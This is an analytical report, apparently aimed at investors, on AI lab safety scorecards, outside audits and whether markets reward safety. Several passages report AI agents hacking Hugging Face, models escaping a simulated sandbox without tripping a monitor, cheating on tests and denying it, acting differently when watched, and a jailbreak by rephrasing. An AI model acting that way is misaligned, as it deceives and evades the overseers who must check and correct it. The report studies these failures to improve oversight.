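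There are too few AI labs to repeat that calculation, but some rough checks suggest that scope matters most among AI scorecards.

The weight given to each domain matters little at the top of the Future of Life Institute's index. In all six domains, Anthropic's published letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. Almost any set of weights would leave these four companies in the same order. However, OpenAI leads narrowly on risk assessment, by too little to change the letter grade, so an investor who cared only about that domain would put it first. Weights matter more further down the index, where Meta, for example, has a worse grade than Alibaba for current harms (D- against C-).

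The institute's safety-frameworks domain uses SaferAI's own set of indicators, and the two graders mostly agree when they assess this same topic. The institute's panel ranked the labs in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is SaferAI's order except for the near-tie between Google DeepMind and Meta. However, SaferAI also supplied the institute with evidence, so the two rankings aren't fully independent. The scores also differ a great deal. Anthropic's framework earned a B- from the panel and 34% from SaferAI, so an investor should compare the order of the labs and ignore the distance from full marks.

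On just the 17 indicators in Stanford's index that cover risks, safeguards and monitoring after release, OpenAI comes first with 12 points, followed by Anthropic with 11 and Google with 6, while DeepSeek drops to sixth with 2. These positions are closer to the Future of Life Institute's ranking, but Mistral rises to fourth with 4 points, and the overall correlation falls to 0.66.

The two scorecards probably rate Mistral differently because they measure different things. Stanford's team gives a point for disclosing a procedure, such as a way for outsiders to report flaws. The institute's panel also considered Mistral's weak results on safety benchmarks and its leaders' habit of playing down the risks. An investor would have to read the indicators to see that both ratings could be right.

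### How a scorecard can mislead

A lab can write a policy mainly to earn points. SaferAI's method is the most exposed to this, because it checks whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good or the lab keeps it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public grading may encourage promises made mainly for reputation. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a system card. The final version of the framework also left out specific danger thresholds that the draft had set, and by then Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

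Investors can look for promises that have never changed what the lab did. If a lab has a detailed release policy but can't name one release that the policy delayed or changed, its points for that policy deserve little weight. SaferAI replies that a framework exists so that outsiders can hold the lab to it, and that a lab with good private practices should write them down. That seems fair, and it is also a reason to read the score as a grade for the written framework.

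A lab can lose points for being candid. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute when its external tests took place relative to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that some tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess those risks earlier. The other labs may do the same or worse, but they didn't disclose their timing, so nobody could criticise them for it. The penalty can't have been large, because OpenAI still scored highest in that domain. But a lab might still decide to leave the question blank next time, so investors should check whether a criticism rests on something the lab volunteered.

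The evidence also goes out of date quickly. SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic applies to a policy that Anthropic replaced on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the old policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the new policy as only a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar promises.

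The institute's evidence ends on 3 June, so it misses the Hugging Face break-in and the intrusions that Anthropic discovered that summer. Stanford scored models that were current in May 2025. Before using any grade, an investor should check whether its evidence predates the lab's latest framework or incidents. SB 53's 30-day rule makes this easier to check for frameworks.

Organisations that publish scorecards can hold policy positions that affect what they measure. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. One of the 37 indicators in its scorecard is whether a company has endorsed that statement. An investor who opposes such a ban could disregard that indicator. The institute says that it chose independent experts without conflicts of interest and publishes the evidence they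 saw, though it keeps their individual grades confidential.

SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework and then ranked it third of 12, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped, and it publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check each of G42's. One of the Stanford index's authors took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the scores were final by then and that a colleague reviewed his work. The team also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude to help gather evidence on six companies, including Anthropic. People checked what the agent found.

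The hardest weakness to fix is that there are only nine labs, whereas ESG researchers had hundreds of companies to study. An investor would like to know whether labs with high grades have fewer accidents. No statistical test could settle that for years, because there are so few labs and serious incidents, and because labs that search harder for incidents tend to find more.

### Whether investors use them

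SaferAI lists investors among the people its scores are for. But there seems to be no public record of an investor refusing to back a lab, or asking for a lower price, because of a grade on any of these scorecards.

The closest precedent comes from a broader ranking by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that scores large technology companies on digital inclusion. Since 2022, a group of investors has used its results to press companies without published principles on ethical AI to adopt some. The investors could easily see whether a company had complied, but they were asking for a document, which is the easiest thing for a company to produce.

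An investor in a lab could use the scorecards as a list of what competitors already do, and ask the lab to do more. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a lab that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. For example, Anthropic's framework describes in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer, while more than half of the 12 companies scored zero on that criterion. If a lab called such an appointment impractical, the investor could ask why a direct competitor can make one.

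The Future of Life Institute found it unclear who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could stop a release. It also noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's internal safety advisers. An investor could ask OpenAI how often its leaders have done so, and on which models.

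## Having a lab's safety claims checked from outside

If an investor asked how often OpenAI's leaders had overruled their safety advisers, the company could give any number, and nobody could disprove it from public documents alone. Checking it would require reading the records of each release decision and talking to the advisers. An outside check differs from a scorecard in that the examiner sees the lab's records, systems or unreleased models.

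*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest proposal for outside checks on labs' safety claims. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such checks. According to The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5 million, some from employees of AI companies. Investors should keep AVERI's advocacy role in mind when reading its case for audits.

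An outside examiner can find weaknesses in the evidence for a lab's safety claims. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how the model was performing inside the company. A grader with a checklist would probably have given Anthropic a point for publishing the report. But the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

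### Commissioning a check

Suppose several funds are about to invest $2 billion in a private lab and want to know whether it follows its own safety framework. They need to settle five things with the lab.

An outside check requires a claim that records can prove true or false, such as "the lab ran every test its framework requires before each of its last three releases".

The examiner then needs access to the evidence for that claim: test logs, release checklists, and the staff who ran the tests and approved the releases. The examiner should also decide which records to look at. If the lab ran 40 tests and misreported four, an examiner who repeats ten at random has a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four, but that chance may be zero if the lab picks the ten.

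The funds should choose the examiner and pay the fee regardless of what the examiner finds. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a check lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. $1 million is 0.05% of a $2 billion investment, but a fund investing $20 million would find it hard to justify paying that much alone, which is a good reason to share the fee.

Labs usually keep control over what an outside examiner publishes. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Investors could let the lab correct factual errors and remove dangerous details, but not change the conclusion. The examiner should be free to say that a removed passage was important.

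Finally, the funds need to agree on what they will receive. Brundage and colleagues propose that the lab's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, get the full report, while outsiders get a summary. A fund with a board observer might therefore see more than the others. Every fund should at least get the conclusion, the period it covers, and a list of what the examiner asked for and was refused.

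### Four levels of assurance

Assurance is the degree of confidence an examiner can give after checking a company's claims against its records and systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance.

| Level | Time and cost | What the examiner sees | What the examiner could conclude | What the examiner could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model from outside, with some safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | "Standard tests found no sign that the model can do this" | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the lab hides |
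| 2: Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of test logs; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | "We reproduced the lab's results, and it followed its release rules for this model" | Problems outside the sample; secret models; skilled fraud |
| 3: High | Years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full; any decision; internal messages about safety | "The lab has trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size" | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion between several parties |
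| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; the hardware itself; sites, without warning | "The lab is keeping to the agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat" | Entirely new ways to cheat |

At level 1, the examiner mostly takes the lab's word for anything beyond the model itself. An investor would learn what the examiner tested and found, but little about how the lab behaves. An examiner could help with most of the six questions only at level 2 or above, because the records cover past incidents and the reasons for releases, and staff can describe disagreements that never reached the board.

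An examiner working at Level 2 still has to assume that the lab isn't actively deceiving them. That seems acceptable for an investor who mainly worries about carelessness, but a Level 2 examination would be a poor basis for trusting a lab that has already misled its own directors.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They gave early 2027 as a possible date for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, but both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments starting soon. An investor who hears that a lab has "passed an audit" should ask which of these levels the audit would have met.

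### What examiners do now

METR's list of partnerships includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but not xAI. Some of its work with these companies goes well beyond testing a finished model. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR also says that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

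Investors can read the published reviews, but they can't expect METR to answer private questions. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about a lab's unreleased models.

AISI, the UK government body, also tests models before release. Its first public trends report covered more than 30 models but combined their results to show general progress, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Combined results are more useful to an investor who owns shares in every lab than to one choosing between labs.

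AISI sometimes names the models it tests. In December 2026 it published results from a test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to ifeng's report on the study (2026). That figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its total, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The newest model in the study had a rate of 32%, but AISI identified it only as DERWENT and did not disclose its developer, so that lab's shareholders can't tell that the result is about their company's next model.

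Government testing can also stop. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its own AI agents acted against real people during a test in summer 2026. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. An investor looking at a model released in August or September should ask whether AISI tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

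Anthropic has indicated that it would accept embedded evaluators, who work inside the lab, and the draft SAFE AI Act would have the government send them. They could watch a release decision as it happened instead of relying on the lab to select the right records afterwards. But working alongside the people they evaluate could make them less independent. Before relying on an embedded evaluator, an investor should find out who pays the evaluator, whether the lab can end the placement, and whether the evaluator can publish without the lab's consent.

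### METR's Hugging Face inquiry

The inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented outside check of a serious incident at a lab. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to do it, and their analysis was 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. According to Greenblatt, the extra visits mattered a great deal. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and complained that the data was incomplete. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also questioned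 nine OpenAI researchers.

To test whether the larger set was complete, the examiners picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. An investor who commissions a check could ask for a similar test, since it reveals missing records without requiring the examiner to see everything.

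The investigators had less access in other areas. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI's own researchers reportedly couldn't use it either. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. The agreement covered material from 26 June onward, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

The agreement also limited the inquiry to seven questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, on whether the design of the cybersecurity test contributed to the behaviour. The investigators did not examine the subjects an investor would care about most: OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the quality of the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. The inquiry is good evidence of how some AI agents behaved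 in one week of July, but it provides very little evidence about whether OpenAI is now a safer company.

METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

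The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, though they stood by their findings. One reader who commented on Greenblatt's post went too far in concluding that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", since the investigators challenged the first set of data and got a better one. But the reader was right that OpenAI could have ended the arrangement at any time. OpenAI's control over the questions probably also mattered more than its control over the wording, because readers can see where something has been removed but can't tell what the investigators would have learned from questions they weren't allowed to ask.

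### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for polluters

No one has run an experiment on how to keep examiners of AI labs independent. The nearest evidence is *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment that changed how environmental auditors worked in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Industrial plants in Gujarat had to submit a pollution audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

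The study covered 473 plants for two years. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. The researchers assigned each of the other plants a randomly chosen auditor, paid from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

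Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the change did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

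About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. The improvement came entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders.

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if, for example, the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

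The lesson about who chooses the examiner applies fairly well to AI. METR doesn't charge labs for assessments, so a lab can't buy a more favorable report the way a textile plant could. But a lab can decline to invite METR back, leaving it without the access it needs. Paying examiners from a central pool would not solve that. The examiner would need a right to return that the lab could not withdraw. Investors could write that right into a contract for as long as the lab was private.

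Rechecking an examiner's work is harder for AI labs than for pollution. Two people who sample the same waste pipe ten days apart should get similar readings. Similarly, a second examiner of an AI lab could rerun a test on a stored copy of a model, or recount the required tests the lab had skipped. But a judgement that the lab's evidence is adequate can't be rechecked in the same way, because two competent examiners might honestly disagree.

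Random assignment requires several examiners to choose from. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year, and far fewer firms have the skills to examine an AI lab. An examiner also needs months to learn how a lab works, so changing examiners every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

The plants' lower pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish them. Investors need a similar way to respond to a bad report, and the obvious one is to withhold money they have not yet paid. If they invest $2 billion in four parts, they could make each payment depend on the examiner's latest finding.

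### How much to trust a good result

Outside tests may miss what matters. A weak tester may fail to draw out a dangerous ability. A high score can also be wrong, because a model that appears to have solved a hard problem may have found the answer somewhere instead. Every model that AISI examined for cheating tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

Better tests would help, but a more convincing answer is to check the company as well as the model. An examiner can use a lab's records to establish whether it skipped a required test, ignored an alarm or released a model against its own rules, without knowing how to measure every danger. The weaknesses METR found in Anthropic's monitoring are some evidence that this works, because they would have mattered whatever the next model could do.

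A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In an interview with Lawfare, Brundage discussed this as "the Volkswagen problem" (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. With AI, the deception could come from the company or from the model itself. In its December study, AISI found that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

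Examiners have mostly read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming on their tests. METR did this with GPT-5 and also asked OpenAI a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident in its results.

That method is losing its value. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from six minutes for the best earlier model. A model that can do that has less need to write down a plan where an examiner might read it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A clean result from a 2026 model is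 therefore weaker evidence than the same result a year earlier. Examiners can partly make up for this by searching records of real use, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested.

Examiners are also in short supply. The Hugging Face inquiry had only three investigators, and the transcripts often ran to millions of words, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They overlooked data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to accept the attackers' view of events. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

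AI allowed the inquiry to be done in six days, so examiners will probably keep using it. It would be safer to use a model from a lab other than the one being examined and have people check a random sample of its work. Brundage and colleagues also want a scheme to accredit new examiners and a body to inspect them, similar to the one that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. Both would take time to set up, and a rush of new examiners could lower standards. Gujarat had plenty of licensed auditors before the experiment, yet 29% of their audits contained a false pass.

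That figure also supports the worry that a certificate may give investors false confidence. Someone who trusted those audits would have been worse informed than someone who had never seen them. METR's review of Anthropic suggests that investors could reduce this danger by asking for the examiner's reasons and refusing to accept a pass mark alone. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not shown it, and anyone told only about the agreement would have missed that finding.

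Investors should also ask when the finding expires. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A finding about a lab's release process might last a year if the same people and rules stayed in place, but one about what a model can do might last only until the lab updates the model, which could be the following week.

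## Whether capital rewards safety once it can see it

A good report from an outside examiner earns a lab money only if it changes what investors pay or demand. Investors could reward a careful lab in four ways.

| Reward | How it would reach the lab | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Higher share price | Buyers pay more for shares in a safer lab | Evidence that ordinary buyers can compare across labs, and enough money acting on it |
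| Cheaper borrowing | Lenders charge less interest | Accidents bad enough to stop a lab repaying its debts |
| Easier funding | Investors who refuse careless labs will back this one | A lab that needs their money |
| Better terms | An investor pays sooner or drops some demands | Evidence that one investor believes |

For any of these to work, investors have to see information about safety and believe it, and an accident has to cost them money.

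A higher share price mostly benefits people who already own shares. A lab that raises $20 billion at a valuation of $990 billion instead of $970 billion sells a 2.02% stake instead of a 2.06% stake, which saves it about $0.4 billion. That would not pay for much safety work. Nearly all of the $20 billion difference in value goes to founders, staff and early investors, so it affects the lab's decisions only through them.

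Lenders may hardly care about safety. In the worked example, the lab is still worth $500 billion after an accident, so a bank that had lent it $100 billion would get its money back. If an accident instead left the lab worthless, lenders would want roughly four percentage points more interest from a careless lab than from a careful one, or about $4 billion a year on the same loan.

Some pension funds refuse to buy tobacco shares, and funds could likewise refuse to back careless labs. That would hurt only a lab that couldn't find other investors. Better terms are probably the first reward a careful private lab could earn, because it would have to convince only one investor. That investor might, for example, pay the whole sum at once instead of in stages.

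### How accurate a grade has to be

In the worked example, a lab is worth $990 billion if investors know it is careful and $970 billion if they know it is careless, and being careful costs the owners $15 billion. Investors start out thinking a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. A scorecard gives a good grade to 80% of careful labs and 50% of careless ones. An audit is more accurate and passes 95% of careful labs and 5% of careless ones. The table shows the results of both tests for 100 careful labs and 100 careless ones.

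| Step | Scorecard | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Careful labs with a good result | 80 | 95 |
| Careless labs with a good result | 50 | 5 |
| Chance that a lab with a good result is careful | 80/130 = 61.5% | 95/100 = 95% |
| Price after a good result | $970bn + 61.5% of $20bn = $982.3bn | $970bn + 95% of $20bn = $989bn |
| Chance that a lab with a bad result is careful | 20/70 = 28.6% | 5/100 = 5% |
| Price after a bad result | $970bn + 28.6% of $20bn = $975.7bn | $970bn + 5% of $20bn = $971bn |
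| Gap between the two prices | $6.6bn | $18bn |
| How much care raises the chance of a good result | 30 percentage points | 90 percentage points |
| What care earns on average | 30% of $6.6bn = $2.0bn | 90% of $18bn = $16.2bn |

Owners who paid for care and then sold their shares would be $13 billion worse off with the scorecard and $1.2 billion better off with the audit.

Grading mistakes reduce the reward for care in two ways. They make a good grade less convincing, which narrows the gap between the two prices, and they make care less likely to change the lab's grade. If a test is wrong equally often about careful and careless labs, it has to be right a little over 93% of the time before care pays.

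Even with the audit, care pays only by a small margin. If some investors ignored the audit, so that prices reflected only nine tenths of what it revealed, care would earn $14.6 billion and would no longer pay.

The reward also shrinks when investors are already fairly sure whether a lab is careful. If they thought 90% of labs were careful, they would suspect that many failed audits were false alarms, and a careful lab would gain only about $12 billion. By the same arithmetic, being careful is profitable only while investors think that between about 23% and 77% of labs are careful. An audit could therefore make most labs careful without making it profitable for the rest.

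Owners who keep some of their shares need less persuading to take care. Without grades, owners gain from taking care if they plan to sell no more than 25% of the company. The scorecard raises that limit only to about 28%, whereas with the audit, owners gain from taking care even if they sell everything.

### Pollution and mine safety

Since 1987, US law has required factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The government first published the figures, called the Toxics Release Inventory, in 1989. *Pollution as News* (1995) measured how share prices responded, after allowing for overall market movements. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in value on the day the figures came out. The loss was small for a large company but statistically significant.

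*Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. *Does The Market Value Environmental Performance?* (Konar and Cohen, 2001) found that big US companies with worse environmental records tended to have less valuable intangible assets, such as reputation.

These results fit the idea that investors pushed companies to clean up, but other people could read the figures too. Journalists were more likely to write about the heaviest polluters, so those companies probably also heard from neighbours and regulators. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of sites after the government added chemicals to the list, and found that those owned by private companies improved faster, even though these companies had no public share price to protect. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for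 Regulating Environmental Emissions* suggests that the cuts at oil refineries were largely a by-product of ordinary pollution rules.

Investors may also punish bad news without rewarding good news. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* found that chemical companies' shares lost value when emissions rose but did not gain when emissions fell. Electric utilities showed the opposite pattern. If investors in AI labs behaved like those in chemical companies, a lab would lose value after an accident but gain nothing from a better test result.

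Mining offers a closer comparison with AI labs, because the disclosure was about safety and appeared in documents written for investors. A 2010 US law requires companies that own mines and report to the SEC to include certain safety violations, legal actions and deaths in their regular reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) added this requirement to the agency's rules, along with a requirement that companies file a current report after receiving certain safety orders.

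The mines' safety records were already public elsewhere, so any change had to come from including them in reports to investors. Economists compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. In the first group, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, while labour productivity fell by just under 1%. Share prices and mutual fund holdings suggested that investors had become more aware of safety. But executives also had to read the figures before signing the reports, and some may have acted before any shareholder complained.

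This is hard to apply to AI because mines have frequent injuries that inspectors count in a standard way, while AI labs have few serious accidents and each lab chooses its own tests.

### Restaurants and heart surgery

Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards to display in their windows in January 1998, two months after a television report showed filthy kitchens. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the scores with revenue from the tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, revenue did not respond to hygiene scores. Afterwards, restaurants with an A had about 5% more revenue than those with a B, and inspection scores rose by about 5%.

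This reward came from customers, who could see the grade when choosing where to eat and might get sick themselves if they ignored a C. A company buying an AI model has no such grade for the risk of a catastrophe, and that risk falls mostly on other people.

Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, but that result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, so admissions were already falling. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect". In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline relative to the rest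 of the state, but found that it was not significant compared with the rest of southern California.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and scores. But the hospital data had been Jin and Leslie's main evidence that higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens rather than more generous inspectors. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (2020), which also examined Los Angeles, warned that small details of a grading scheme can bring inspectors under the influence of the businesses they inspect. Businesses have more reason to seek that influence once a grade is worth 5% of revenue.

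Heart surgery shows how grades can do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of patients who had bypass surgery. A surgeon can lower this rate by operating better or by turning away patients who are likely to die. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but only as far as they could observe it. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier patients.

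In *Is More Information Better?* (2002), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues compared elderly patients in those two states with patients elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They studied everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as everyone who had the surgery, because hospitals can largely choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. They used patients' hospital bills and days in hospital from the year before to measure how ill the patients had been.

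Patients who had bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania were 2% to 5% less ill than before, relative to those in other states, while heart-attack patients as a group were not. The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, but all the extra operations were on healthier people, who gained no clear benefit. Among patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points. The reports helped more of the sickest patients reach teaching hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that in the short run the reports left patients worse off overall.

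An AI lab's equivalent of a very sick patient is a hard test. If investors judged a lab by the tests it failed, it could skip the hard ones or stop inviting the outside experts who were best at breaking its safeguards. If they judged it by the accidents its customers had, it could keep its most dangerous model for internal use, where outsiders would be less likely to hear about a failure.

### What investors in AI labs look at

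No published survey seems to have asked investors what they want to know about AI labs' safety practice. The nearest evidence is what analysts write for investors.

PitchBook, which sells research on private companies, scores AI companies on five measures (Rolfes, 2026, *Anthropic*). Revenue quality counts for 25% of the score, efficient use of capital, governance and strength of market position for 20% each, and independence from suppliers of computing power for the remaining 15%. None of the five covers how a lab tests its models, protects them or handles incidents. The governance score is mainly about the company's legal form and who controls it.

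PitchBook scored Anthropic 8.2 out of 10, xAI 5.0 and OpenAI 4.8. Anthropic's lead may not be a reward for safety. The Future of Life Institute's panel also placed Anthropic first, but it gave OpenAI a C and xAI an F, while PitchBook put xAI slightly ahead of OpenAI. PitchBook's list of what Anthropic's prospectus needed to explain covered margins, revenue, computing costs and control of the company.

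Investors seem to have asked similar questions when Anthropic listed. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that growth was the main question for some. Revenue had grown 47% between the second and third quarters, after growing 144% the quarter before. Five analysts already recommended the shares, with an average target price of about $116.

Some investors raise safety in public, as New York City's comptroller did when he urged Anthropic to pause its listing. Others may ask in private. But PitchBook leaves safety out of a scoring system it sells to investors, which would be odd if safety were a large part of how they valued labs.

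### What business customers and governments reward

Safety could also raise a lab's value by increasing sales. Rolfes estimated that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June 2026, and that more than 1,000 of them paid over $1 million a year. Anthropic courts these customers by stressing how careful it is. But Rolfes attributed their loyalty mainly to the quality of its coding tools and the trouble of switching, since customers had built the tools into their software and compliance systems. Some may have chosen Anthropic because their compliance staff trusted it, but revenue figures don't distinguish them from customers who just wanted better code.

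In the clearest case of a customer responding to a lab's restrictions, the lab lost business. The US military labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after Amodei refused to remove safeguards from the company's model, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by June the military had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. But few customers would make the same demands as a military, and the dispute was over military use, not over whether the lab tests its models properly.

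Governments can also make weak safeguards expensive. In June, Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. According to media reports that Roytburg cites, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest shareholders, had found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable by rephrasing a question, and had reported this to the White House. If so, a well-informed investor reported a safety problem to the government even though doing so could lower the value of its own shares in the lab. Amazon also sells competing models, so safety may not have been its only motive.

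Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives described the ability as normal in any model that writes secure code. Chris Wysopal, one of the signatories, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government judged the danger. That uncertainty weakens the incentive to fund safety work, because a lab and its investors don't know which work will protect the lab's revenue if they can't tell which weakness will lead to a ban.

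### What Anthropic's share price can show

SAN suggested that if Anthropic got a premium valuation for its approach to safety, that would indicate that the market preferred safety to speed. Anthropic did get a very high valuation, but its revenue in the first half of 2026 was also about 1,300% higher than a year earlier. To isolate the value of safety, an investor would need to compare Anthropic with a lab that had the same products and growth but worse safety practice, and no such lab exists.

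A group of scientists called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" the day before its shares began trading, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). The shares still opened 34% above the offer price. Investors may have disagreed with the scientists, thought the criticism irrelevant to profits or never heard of it. Despite xAI's F, SpaceX gained 19% on its first day, slightly more than Anthropic's 17%. First-day gains depend heavily on how low the company and its banks set the offer price, so neither figure is much evidence of how investors value safety.

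The announcement on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model is a better test, because it gave investors news of caution on a known date. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan. They closed 15.86% higher, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

Safety alone does not easily explain a gain that large. In the worked example, a lab that investors know is careful is worth only about 2% more than one they know is careless. The delay could account for most of a 16% rise only if investors thought that accidents were far more likely or costly than the example assumes, and that six weeks of extra work would prevent many of them.

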